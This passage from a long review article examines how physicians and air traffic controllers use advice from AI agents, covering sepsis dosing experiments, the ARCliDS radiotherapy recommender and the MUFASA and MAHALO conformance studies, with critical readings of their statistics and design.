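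Five experienced intensive-care physicians first scored every possible plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's advice. The researchers called a plan optimal if it had the highest score for that patient. Each patient had one to four optimal plans, and the top score was sometimes only 5. The panel discussed 28 of the 88 plans because members' scores were far apart.

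Each participant saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each treated four to six patients and had no advice for one of them, chosen at random.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
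| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who ignored the advice completely would have got about 47.1%, which accounts for more than half of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8%. The remaining 9 points could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and neither of the other two kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. The only significant difference was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid. In the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores, that difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

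After seeing these results, Sivaraman and colleagues looked at how physicians had used the single recommendation. They called two treatment plans adjacent if they differed by one step in either fluid or vasopressors, but not both. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose a plan adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% of those without advice, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). These adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. For one patient with pneumonia and falling blood pressure, physicians who had seen a recommendation close to adding a vasopressor without fluid were 18 percentage points more likely to choose that plan.

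The researchers call this "advice adaptation". It resembles the negotiation in the 2023 study, but there is some evidence that it improved decisions here. However, moving one step away from bad advice helps only if a good plan is next to it. The recommendation was optimal for about two of the six patients, so the evidence for adaptation comes from about four. Physicians also adopted the exact recommendation more often than they would have chosen that plan without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

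The reason a single recommendation worked better than a list is unclear. Some physicians found several conflicting options frustrating. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. One of them said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. If that feeling explains part of the result, it might wear off once physicians see such advice every day.

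### What the doctors were anticipating

None of the four experiments asked clinicians to predict the advice or to say for which patients it would be wrong. In the simulated ward, physicians worked out their own doses and then compared them with the advice, and many clinicians in the think-aloud study did much the same. They were mostly trying to find the right dose rather than predict what the agent would recommend.

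This works well against gross errors and requires no knowledge of the agent, but it is only as good as the doctor's own judgement. In the complex cases, physicians without advice chose an optimal plan less than half the time. On average they picked nearly eight different plans for the same patient. A doctor who is wrong will be suspicious of correct advice, and will be reassured if the agent makes the same mistake.

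The clinicians had little chance to learn where the advice was unreliable. They saw it for at most a dozen patients, made one decision about each, and didn't find out how the patient fared. In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues observed that clinicians' trust in the agent rarely depended on the type of patient, which in Lee and See's terms means it had little specificity.

Some clinicians had expectations of the agent, but these were not always accurate. Eight expected it to follow the usual guidelines and recommend fluid before a vasopressor. One said "I'm rapidly losing faith" after it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed acceptable. The original AI Clinician is known to recommend vasopressors more often than doctors give them. Telling clinicians this in advance would be easy, but none of these experiments tested whether it would help.

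The clinicians had a better idea of what information the agent lacked. Eleven wanted to do a bedside check, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs, to find out whether more fluid would help. One said they would do these checks if the agent recommended a different amount of fluid from the one they would give. A doctor who does this does not need to know in advance whether the agent is right, because the difference prompts the doctor to collect information that neither had.

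### When good advice is unexpected

Comparing the advice with one's own dose has a more basic drawback, which is that advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the doctor would have done. Suppose, as in the first section, that a doctor is right for 75 patients in 100 and an agent for 85. If each patient has two possible doses and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the agent's, the numbers are roughly:

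| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 64 | 11 |
| Doctor wrong | 21 | 4 |

The doctor and the agent choose the same dose for 68 patients, so the advice can only help with the other 32. The agent is right about 21 of those and wrong about 11. The doctor gets the dose right for 75 patients if she rejects all 32 recommendations and for 85 if she accepts them all. To do better than 85, she has to reject wrong advice at more than about 1.9 times the rate at which she rejects right advice (21 / 11 ≈ 1.9), even though all 32 recommendations look wrong to her at first.

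The physicians in the simulated ward stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often as safe advice, a high enough ratio for selectively overriding the agent to be better than always following it. But the unsafe advice they received was extreme, and some of the safe advice was probably close to what they had already chosen. When the doctor and the agent disagree over reasonable doses, the ratio could easily be below 1.9, in which case the doctor would do better to follow the agent every time.

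An agent may do better than doctors on average but occasionally give bad advice, and doctors have no context for telling the good advice from the bad. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Explanations might supply that context, but Nagendran and colleagues point out a paradox. An agent is valuable partly because it can find patterns doctors do not see, yet doctors may be convinced only by an explanation that fits what they already know about physiology.

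One clinician in the 2023 study said an agent would be convincing if it matched their own decisions 95% of the time. Such an agent could save a doctor from being woken at night, but it would improve few decisions. Other clinicians rejected advice to start vasopressors before fluid because it contradicted their training. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some evidence supports giving vasopressors early, so it is impossible to say whether these clinicians avoided a mistake or missed a better treatment.

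The 2026 experiment cannot resolve this either, because it judged every decision by expert opinion. If the system had recommended a better treatment than the experts chose, the researchers would have counted it as bad advice and scored physicians well for rejecting it. The experiment can test whether physicians resist advice that experts consider poor, but not whether they accept advice better than the experts' own.

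Several clinicians said they would trust an agent more if a credible trial showed that it improved outcomes. The doctor in the example would learn from such a trial that surprising advice is right more often than not, which is a good reason to accept it by default. She would still not know which 11 of the 32 surprising recommendations to reject. Sivaraman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers and medical experts should test particular recommendations for particular types of patient, and introduce them in stages. This would give doctors more useful information, but each test would need enough patients of the relevant type to be reliable.

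### People and AI in other tasks

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that people find it hard to tell which advice to follow. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

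When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. In the spacecraft-landing game, however, students who landed better were no better at predicting when the agent would fail. This may be because someone who recognises a bird can check the AI's answer directly, whereas a landing can look wrong halfway down and still succeed. A sepsis dose could resemble either case, because a doctor can recognise a tenfold overdose at once but can't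 tell whether a small dose will benefit the patient two days later.

The six complex sepsis cases fit the first pattern, because the physicians outperformed the system and did somewhat better still with its single recommendation, though the improvement was not significant. If the AI Clinician were better than doctors, as its designers first claimed, the second pattern would be more likely. Doctors would improve with its advice but lose some of the benefit by overruling it when it was right. They would still guard against rare disasters, which an average score can easily hide.

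In an update in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern for generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results collected. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. The update also leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about dosing agents.

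The two analyses differ on explanations, which made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated in the update with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that explanations were associated with gains when people learned how their decisions turned out, and with losses when they did not. This is only a correlation across studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

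If feedback matters, the sepsis experiments may underestimate how much explanations could help a doctor who uses the same agent for months. But feedback in intensive care is hard to learn from, since a patient may survive a bad dose or die despite a good one.

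## Adapting radiotherapy with an agent that forecasts outcomes

The clinicians in the sepsis experiments mostly judged a recommended dose by comparing it with their own. ARCliDS, a radiotherapy agent, recommends a dose and also forecasts how each possible dose would affect the tumour and the healthy tissue around it, so physicians can check the forecasts too.

### The decision part-way through treatment

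Doctors usually split a course of radiotherapy into portions called fractions and measure the dose in gray (Gy). A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour, but also more likely to cause a complication such as inflamed lungs. Patients respond differently, and some of the differences appear only after treatment has started. In response-adaptive radiotherapy, doctors repeat scans and blood tests part-way through, then raise or lower the dose in the remaining fractions.

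For lung cancer, ARCliDS treats adaptation as a single decision after 20 of 30 daily fractions. The standard fraction is 2 Gy, so raising the last ten to 3 Gy would increase the total from 60 to 70 Gy. Patients with liver cancer receive three much larger fractions and wait a month, and some then receive two more. The standard liver fraction is 10 Gy.

### How ARCliDS chooses a dose

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, describe a system with two parts. The first is a model of the patient, which works in three steps:

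1. A formula estimates how much radiation the tumour and the nearby organ will absorb at a given dose per fraction.
2. Neural networks combine this estimate with other features of the patient, such as tumour size and proteins in the blood, to forecast the chance of tumour control and the chance of a complication.
3. A reward function turns the two chances into a score.

The basic score is:

r = chance of control × (1 − chance of complication)

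This is the chance of controlling the tumour without a complication if the two events are independent. The designers add 1 point if control is above 50% and complications are below 50%. For lung cancer, they instead add 2 points if control is above 70% and complications are below 17.2%, which were the goals of an earlier clinical trial.

The second part is the agent, a neural network that learns the Q-value of each dose by practising on the model. Because only one decision remains, the Q-value is just the expected score for that dose. The agent therefore has no long-term strategy that could puzzle a physician, but its forecasts and its reward can still produce surprising advice, as these invented forecasts for a lung patient show:

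| Dose per fraction | Control | Complication | Basic score | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Gy | 60% | 8% | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2.4 Gy | 71% | 17% | 0.59 | 2.59 |
| 2.8 Gy | 80% | 23% | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 3.2 Gy | 84% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.57 |

The agent recommends 2.4 Gy, although 2.8 Gy has a higher basic score, because only 2.4 Gy meets both trial goals and so earns the larger bonus. If the forecast of complications at 2.4 Gy were 18% instead of 17%, that dose would lose the larger bonus and the agent would recommend 2.8 Gy. *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation* (2022) warns more generally that small forecasting errors can change such recommendations considerably, especially when there are few patients to learn from.

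ARCliDS learned from complete records of only 67 lung and 71 liver patients. Niraula and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic patients to train the agent, but these add no information about how real patients respond, because the synthetic outcomes come from the same model.

The forecasts are moderately accurate. Given one lung patient whose tumour was controlled and one whose tumour was not, the model gives the first a higher chance of control about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for lung complications is 79%. For the liver, the figures are 74% for tumour control and 68% for complications, but they vary widely between test samples.

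Since nobody knows the best dose for each patient, the researchers checked whether the recommendations changed the dose in a sensible direction. They counted a lower dose than the doctors had given as an improvement if the patient had suffered a complication, and a higher dose as an improvement if the tumour had grown back without a complication. By this standard, ARCliDS improved 74% of the decisions that had turned out badly for lung patients, but only 30% for liver patients. These percentages don't measure whether the new doses would have changed the outcomes.

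### What the physician sees

The physician sees a recommended dose, averaged over five versions of the agent, with a margin of uncertainty. A plot beside it shows the chance of tumour control on one axis and the chance of a complication on the other. Every dose in the permitted range is a point on the plot, coloured from yellow for the lowest to red for the highest, and a green diamond marks the recommendation. Further charts compare the patient's features with those of other patients.

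Unlike most of the explanations in the earlier experiments, these forecasts show the agent's predictions for every option, including the ones it rejected. A saliency map, for example, shows which inputs influenced the agent's choice. A physician could believe every forecast in the table above and still choose 2.0 Gy for a patient whose lungs are already weak, because a complication would be especially dangerous for him. She would be disagreeing with the agent only about how to weigh the outcomes. The reward bars in the tank game allowed a similar comparison, but in points rather than in terms a physician already uses.

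Researchers can also check forecasts against what happens. Of 100 patients with a forecast 20% chance of a complication, about 20 should have one. This check works less well for doses the patients did not receive, which a physician needs to compare. An early version of the model sometimes forecast that more radiation would control a tumour less, so the designers changed it to make the chances of tumour control and of complications both rise with the dose. That rise is therefore an assumption, and the estimate of how steep it is for a particular patient depends on limited data.

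The margin of uncertainty can also mislead. It is the standard error of the five versions' average, which measures how much the outputs of retrained versions differ. Training 20 versions instead of five would roughly halve it without adding information about the patient. All five versions were also trained on data from the same patients, so their outputs can be close together and still be wrong.

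### How evaluators used the advice

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) tested ARCliDS with 13 physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) from two American cancer centres. Nine evaluators each assessed 8 past lung patients, and eight each assessed 9 past liver patients; four people did both. For each patient, the evaluators studied the scans and treatment plan, chose a dose for the remaining fractions and rated their confidence. They then saw ARCliDS's output and gave their dose and confidence again.

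Evaluators changed 41 of 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver decisions (47%). But when the researchers tested each evaluator and each patient separately, most tests showed no significant shift in dose. These results are compatible because increases and decreases can cancel out, and each test had only eight or nine pairs of doses, too few to detect a modest shift.

Some of the changes might have happened without any advice. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing advice. The second page also did not show evaluators their first dose, so an evaluator who misremembered 2.4 Gy as 2.5 would count as having changed the decision.

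The further an evaluator's first dose was from the recommendation, the more they tended to move towards it, with correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. These figures are also hard to interpret, because both the distance and the movement are calculated by subtracting the first dose. If the first dose, the second dose and the recommendation were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the correlation would still be about 0.5. The evaluators' two doses were related, which makes this effect smaller, but it probably still explains part of the correlations.

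About three quarters of the changes for lung patients raised the dose, and about three quarters of those for liver patients lowered it. Even by the system's own forecasts, the new doses were hardly better. The basic score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.001 for changed lung decisions and 0.006 for changed liver decisions. The median change in score for lung patients was slightly negative. Niraula and colleagues interpret these results as an overall improvement, which seems generous.

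The evaluators' written remarks suggest that they examined the forecasts closely. Some thought it odd that the chance of lung complications hardly rose with a much larger dose. Some used the forecasts to choose their own dose instead of the recommended one, particularly to reduce complications. This is promising, because they could not have noticed the nearly flat complication curve from a recommended dose alone. But there were only 48 remarks, and a few people wrote many of them.

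A forecast can also mislead, as one evaluator's response shows. For a liver patient, the evaluator first chose 7 Gy per fraction, then changed to 4 Gy after seeing a recommendation of 4.2 Gy. The evaluator remarked that the chance of tumour control was nearly the same at every dose, so it might be possible to omit the last two fractions. However, the researchers attribute the high, nearly constant forecasts to the training data, in which 95 of 99 liver patients had tumour control. With so few failures in the data, the model could not reliably identify doses that were too low, but the evaluator may have taken its forecasts as evidence that low doses were safe.

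### Trust and confidence

The closer an evaluator's final dose was to the recommendation, the higher their trust rating tended to be (correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver). This is weak evidence that trust led people to follow the advice, because the rating partly measures agreement. It was based on four questions worth up to five points in total, with two points for agreeing with the recommended dose and three for finding the forecasts and the two margins of uncertainty reasonable. Each evaluator also gave the rating just after choosing the final dose, so the choice may have influenced it.

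Two lung evaluators never changed a dose. Niraula and colleagues say neither believed in the system, but one gave it the highest trust score every time, which required agreeing with the recommended dose. This evaluator might have had no reason to change their doses because they were already close to the recommended ones. The other evaluator, who later cut the liver dose, objected that trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations".

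Studies in this field often measure trust by self-report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust explicitly and 41 of those relied mainly on self-report.

Evaluators were more confident in liver doses near the standard 10 Gy, both before the advice (a correlation of 0.32) and after it (0.48). For lung doses, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09, neither significant. The correlation after the advice rose to 0.29 and became significant when the researchers left out the two evaluators who never changed a dose. If physicians feel safer near the standard dose, they will find it harder to accept advice to depart from it, even when the advice is right.

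### More agreement, but perhaps a shared error

Evaluators agreed with one another more after seeing the advice. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. It rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver. Even with the advice, about 80% of the variation came from differences between evaluators or chance. The uncertainty ranges before and after the advice overlap widely, so the true increase could be small.

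Agreement among physicians can increase whether the doses get better or worse. Even so, greater agreement is often considered a benefit in itself. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026) lists reduced variability among the potential advantages of AI. There is a good argument for this view, since a patient's dose should not depend on which physician is on duty.

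Suppose three physicians choose 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 Gy for the same patient. The agent recommends 2.8 Gy, and each physician moves halfway towards it, to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 Gy. The gap between the highest and lowest dose shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 Gy, so the physicians agree more closely whether or not their doses have improved. If the best dose is 2.8 Gy, their average error also halves, from 0.8 to 0.4 Gy. But if it is 2.0 Gy, their average error rises from 0.27 to 0.4 Gy, and all three now give too much.

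A shared error is also harder to notice. A colleague's second opinion is normally partly independent, but less so if the colleague has seen the same recommendation. Experience may not protect physicians either. Niraula and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience. Their own experiment did not include deliberately faulty advice, so it cannot show how often evaluators would have followed such advice.

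### Evidence from patients

The best available test of whether higher doses help lung patients is a randomised trial of adaptive radiotherapy that did not use ARCliDS. *Primary Results of NRG-RTOG1106/ECOG-ACRIN 6697* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the standard 60 Gy in 30 fractions with treatment that concentrated extra radiation on the parts of the tumour still active on a mid-treatment scan. The adaptive group received an average of 71 Gy. After two years, the cancer had not progressed in or near the treated area in 59.5% of the standard group and 54.6% of the adaptive group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Serious side effects and survival did not differ significantly either.

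These results support the evaluator who distrusted higher lung doses, and make it doubtful that the other evaluators' mostly upward changes would have helped patients. The fall in the tumour's scan signal by mid-treatment was not associated with later tumour control either, which casts some doubt on adapting the dose to that signal. But the trial had only 127 eligible patients, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. ARCliDS also uses blood proteins, genetic markers and different scan features, and it can recommend lower doses as well as higher ones.

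An earlier trial found that giving every patient a higher dose was harmful. NRG Oncology's *Summary of Research Results for NRG-RTOG 1106/ECOG-ACRIN 6697* (2025) suggests that adapting the dose and limiting exposure of healthy organs at least partly prevented this harm. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing patients in different trials.

The evaluators' willingness to change doses might also differ with real patients. *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) describes a prostate cancer system that designs radiation plans by finding similar past patients. Physicians compared its plans with human ones without knowing the source of either. They preferred the system's plan for 83% of 50 patients who had already been treated, but for only 61% of 50 awaiting treatment. The two groups contained different patients, which may explain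 part of the drop. Tom Purdie, one of the system's developers, thought that when plans were equally good, physicians went back to the kind they had used before.

The patients in the ARCliDS experiment had already been treated, and their data had been used to train the system. Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that its forecasts would probably be less accurate for new patients, and call for prospective and randomised studies. No later study of ARCliDS with physicians or patients seems to have been published. *21MB059 Adaptive Radiotherapy*, an undated page from Moffitt Cancer Center's innovation office, describes the use of ARCliDS within treatment-planning software as a future step.

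DiTusa, Alexandrian and colleagues (2026) built a similar display, which they describe in *Developing a web‐based dashboard for adaptive radiotherapy workflows*. It tracks how the dose and the anatomy change during treatment, and they tried it on the records of ten patients. They say adaptive radiotherapy lacks reliable thresholds for when to change a plan.

Clinicians seem to want such thresholds. A talk in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's congress, reports that clinicians made limited routine use of several decision-support models, partly because the results were hard to interpret and had no clear threshold for action. They preferred models tied to a specific decision. Thresholds would save time but leave less room for the physician's judgement about a particular patient. They can also make recommendations too sensitive to small changes in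 the forecast, as in the invented lung case, where a one-point change moved the recommended dose from 2.4 to 2.8 Gy.

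## Air traffic controllers and advice that matches or departs from their own solutions

Air traffic controllers can see on radar whether two aircraft stayed far enough apart, whereas doctors often can't tell, even afterwards, whether a dose was right. But there are usually several safe ways to keep aircraft apart, and controllers differ in which they prefer, so an agent can give good advice that a particular controller would never have chosen. Researchers have tested whether controllers respond better when the advice resembles their own solutions.

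### Keeping aircraft apart

Each controller manages the traffic in a block of airspace called a sector. At cruising heights, aircraft typically have to stay at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to break both limits at once are in conflict. The controller resolves it by telling one or both pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

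When two aircraft at the same level are heading for the same point, the controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, turn both a little, or send one to another level. She also decides how close they may come. A gap of 10 miles leaves more room for error than one of 6 miles, but takes the aircraft further from their planned routes. An aircraft that turns later has to turn more sharply. To end up 7 miles to one side of its original path, it has to turn by about 10 degrees if it has 40 miles to do it, but by about 20 degrees if it has only 20.

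Existing tools predict flight paths and warn of conflicts but leave the solution to the controller. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation automates these decisions. According to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, started from the question of whether automation should be "conformal to the human", "transparent to the human", or both. Conformal advice matches what the controller would have done. Transparent advice comes with reasons, which a controller presumably needs most when the advice differs from her own plan.

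### Controllers judging their own solutions

An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance without building an agent. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes how sixteen experienced controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand, meeting the same conflict four times without realising it. In a second session, they received advice that seemed to come from a computer but was either a replay of their own earlier solution or a colleague's different but safe solution.

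The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

One possible reason is that controllers don't solve the same conflict the same way every time. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) had 14 controllers and trainees resolve one conflict four times each. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one broad measure, but only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Westin later analysed the solutions from all three experiments in his thesis and found a similar pattern. Controllers tended to repeat the outline of a solution, such as passing one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and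 size of the turn.

Controllers might also be wary of computers, or of advice from anyone. In the follow-up, five experienced controllers received some advice labelled as coming from a controller and some labelled as coming from automation. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their decisions showed no such preference. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a preference in their decisions.

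Inconsistency limits how well any agent can match its user. Suppose a controller solves a certain conflict one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time. An agent that replays one of her past solutions at random would match her next one in only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, and an agent that always recommends her more common solution would match it in 75%. Controllers rejected nearly a quarter of the safe solutions they had devised themselves, so a rejection is weak evidence that the advice is bad.

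### Three sources of advice

Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) report MAHALO's main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 controllers but excluded two because of errors in their data, leaving 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). The controllers averaged about 19 years' experience.

Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six situations repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and advised them on two of the same conflicts. The advice came from three sources:

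- Personal advice imitated the individual controller. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but had too little data for the networks to learn reliably. They instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal models from those by hand.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
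- Optimised advice came from a reinforcement-learning agent that never saw the controllers' solutions.

The agent used Q-learning to adjust the settings of an existing algorithm, which then commanded the turns. The algorithm treats each aircraft like an electric charge. Other aircraft have the same charge and repel it, while its destination has the opposite charge and attracts it. The main settings were the separation distance to aim for and the look-ahead time, which determined how early the algorithm would command a turn. The researchers rewarded the agent for keeping aircraft apart and close to their planned paths.

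The agent's advice differed greatly between the two countries because the researchers gave it different settings to choose from. In Italy, it recommended turns of around 15 degrees at 20 seconds into each run and aimed for gaps of 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other. In Sweden, it gave its advice 96 to 114 seconds into the run and aimed for gaps of 10.7 and 10.5 miles. The advice, which Westin and colleagues call "optimal" in both cases, was at best optimal for the options and reward they had chosen.

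The researchers also varied the display. The simplest version showed only a line in the recommended direction. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The third also gave a written explanation that included the advice's target distance. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, three sources and three displays.

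Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, reverse the direction of the turn or change the aircraft's level instead. Only those in Sweden could reject the advice outright, which let them move the other aircraft.

### How controllers responded

If people simply preferred advice that copied them, personal advice should have done best everywhere. Controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice show a less regular pattern:

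| Conflict | Gap the optimised advice aimed for | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | No clear overall difference | – |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group | Optimised |

The controllers' actions mostly matched these ratings. In the first Italian conflict, they generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and slightly adjusted the other two kinds. They changed the advice's target gap between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice, 1.62 miles for personal advice and 1.52 miles for group advice. In the second Swedish conflict, they generally accepted personal and group advice, and often slightly adjusted the optimised advice or reversed its turn.

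The other effects were less consistent. Controllers' ratings of how well they understood the advice differed significantly only in Sweden, where group advice seemed hardest to understand in the first conflict and optimised advice in the second. They responded significantly faster to personal than to group advice in only one of the four conflicts. Workload also differed in only one conflict, rising as the advice became less personal (p = 0.044). With seven measures and four conflicts, one or two results at that level would be expected by chance, so the workload result is weak evidence.

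When asked whether the system had solved the first Italian conflict the way they would have, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice built to copy them. The hand-built models had evidently failed to predict what many of these controllers would do. Westin and colleagues point out that they had only six solutions to build each model from, and that most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

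The results are more consistent if the labels are ignored. In the three conflicts with clear differences, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated as most like their own solutions. This suggests that conformance does matter and that the personal models' advice often didn't match what controllers would have done. But controllers gave both ratings together, just after responding to the advice, so someone who liked it may have scored it highly on both.

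### Preferred distances and explanations

Westin and colleagues found that the gap controllers usually liked to leave between aircraft was a better guide to how they responded to the optimised advice. For each conflict, they split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual gap was to the one the advice aimed for. The closer half generally responded more favourably. In the second Italian conflict, when the display included the written explanation, the closer half's median change to the recommended gap was 0 miles, compared with 2.57 miles for the other half.

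The evidence for this is reasonable but not strong. The researchers made 84 comparisons, across seven measures, three displays and four conflicts, and about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer half. However, the researchers chose the split after noticing that controllers tended to fall into two clusters, so a new experiment would be a fairer test.

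These clusters are also a problem for group advice. If half the controllers prefer to leave 6 miles and the other half 10, an agent that aims for the average of 8 suits nobody, and one that copies the more common habit suits at most about half of them.

The more detailed displays had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less favourable with them. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the optimised and personal advice fell as the display showed more, while agreement with the group advice rose. Westin and colleagues suggest that showing the distance the advice aims for makes it easier for a controller to see that she would choose a different one. Controllers whose preference was close to the advice tended to respond the same or better with more information, and the others usually responded worse.

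This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by whether it makes people accept advice. CORDIS describes a thought experiment in which the advice is poor, so a good explanation should make controllers less willing to follow it. In MAHALO, though, the explanations seem mainly to have revealed different preferences. A controller who reduced a 10.5-mile gap to 8 miles was not necessarily correcting an error, because both distances are well above the minimum.

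Another experiment also found little benefit from showing more information. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 experts and students solutions from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. The first display showed only the solution and the instructions to give. The second added a heat map of safe and dangerous paths, and the third presented the solution as a storyboard with alternatives.

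For easy conflicts, people rated how easy the solution was to understand at 4.56 out of 5 with the plain display, 3.67 with the heat map and 3.56 with the storyboard. With all three, they felt they understood about equally well why the algorithm had chosen the solution. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. However, people's ratings of an explanation can differ greatly from what they learn from it, as they did in the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment.

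### What acceptance leaves out

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. MUFASA supports the claim about acceptability fairly well, because it replayed the controllers' own solutions. MAHALO adds less support than its size suggests, because its personal models were unreliable. Its three kinds of advice also differed in timing, which aircraft they moved and the size of the turn, so it is hard to say which difference controllers were responding to.

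The experiment provides even less evidence about reinforcement learning, because only the optimised advice came from a learning agent, and that agent only adjusted settings. A fairer test would compare two agents that differ only in that one receives extra reward for proposing solutions that resemble the controller's own.

Neither project measured appropriate reliance. MUFASA's advice was always workable and safe, and MAHALO's experiment included no deliberately dangerous advice. A controller who accepted everything would have done no harm, so the results can't show whether conformance helps people reject bad advice. Conformance could easily make bad advice harder to reject. Westin warns that personalised systems can affect trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

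How much harm an agent does by copying a controller's usual solutions depends on the kind of error she makes. Suppose she usually handles a certain conflict well but makes a slip one time in ten when she is tired. The agent would recommend the correct turn every time and could catch the slip. But if she always leaves too little room for aircraft that climb slowly, the agent learns this habit from her records and recommends it back to her. She agrees because the advice is what she expected, and she may feel more confident than if she had worked alone.

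Copying a group instead of an individual would remove some personal habits but keep those the whole group shares. An agent that always matches its user's decisions can't improve on them, just as sepsis advice is useful only when it differs from the dose the doctor would have chosen.

Advice based on a controller's own solutions may also change the habits it copies. According to CORDIS, MAHALO's advice always moved only one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. A controller who sees such advice all day might gradually adopt its style. If designers then retrained the agent on that controller's recent solutions, it would partly be learning from its own advice.

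Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the controller sets some parameters, such as the separation distance, and the agent optimises the rest. This seems sensible where the choice between safe solutions is mainly a matter of preference. The controller would know one important feature of every recommendation in advance, and the agent could still find a better turn than the controller would. Designers would need to limit the settings so that a controller who prefers small gaps could not reduce the safety margin too far.

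### Grading agents as trainees

Designers can hold an agent to the standard that all controllers learn instead of matching it to one controller. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, takes this approach. For an assessment published in January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted NATS's course for new trainees, which lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector. They rebuilt the exercises in a computer model of British airspace and called the result Machine Basic Training.

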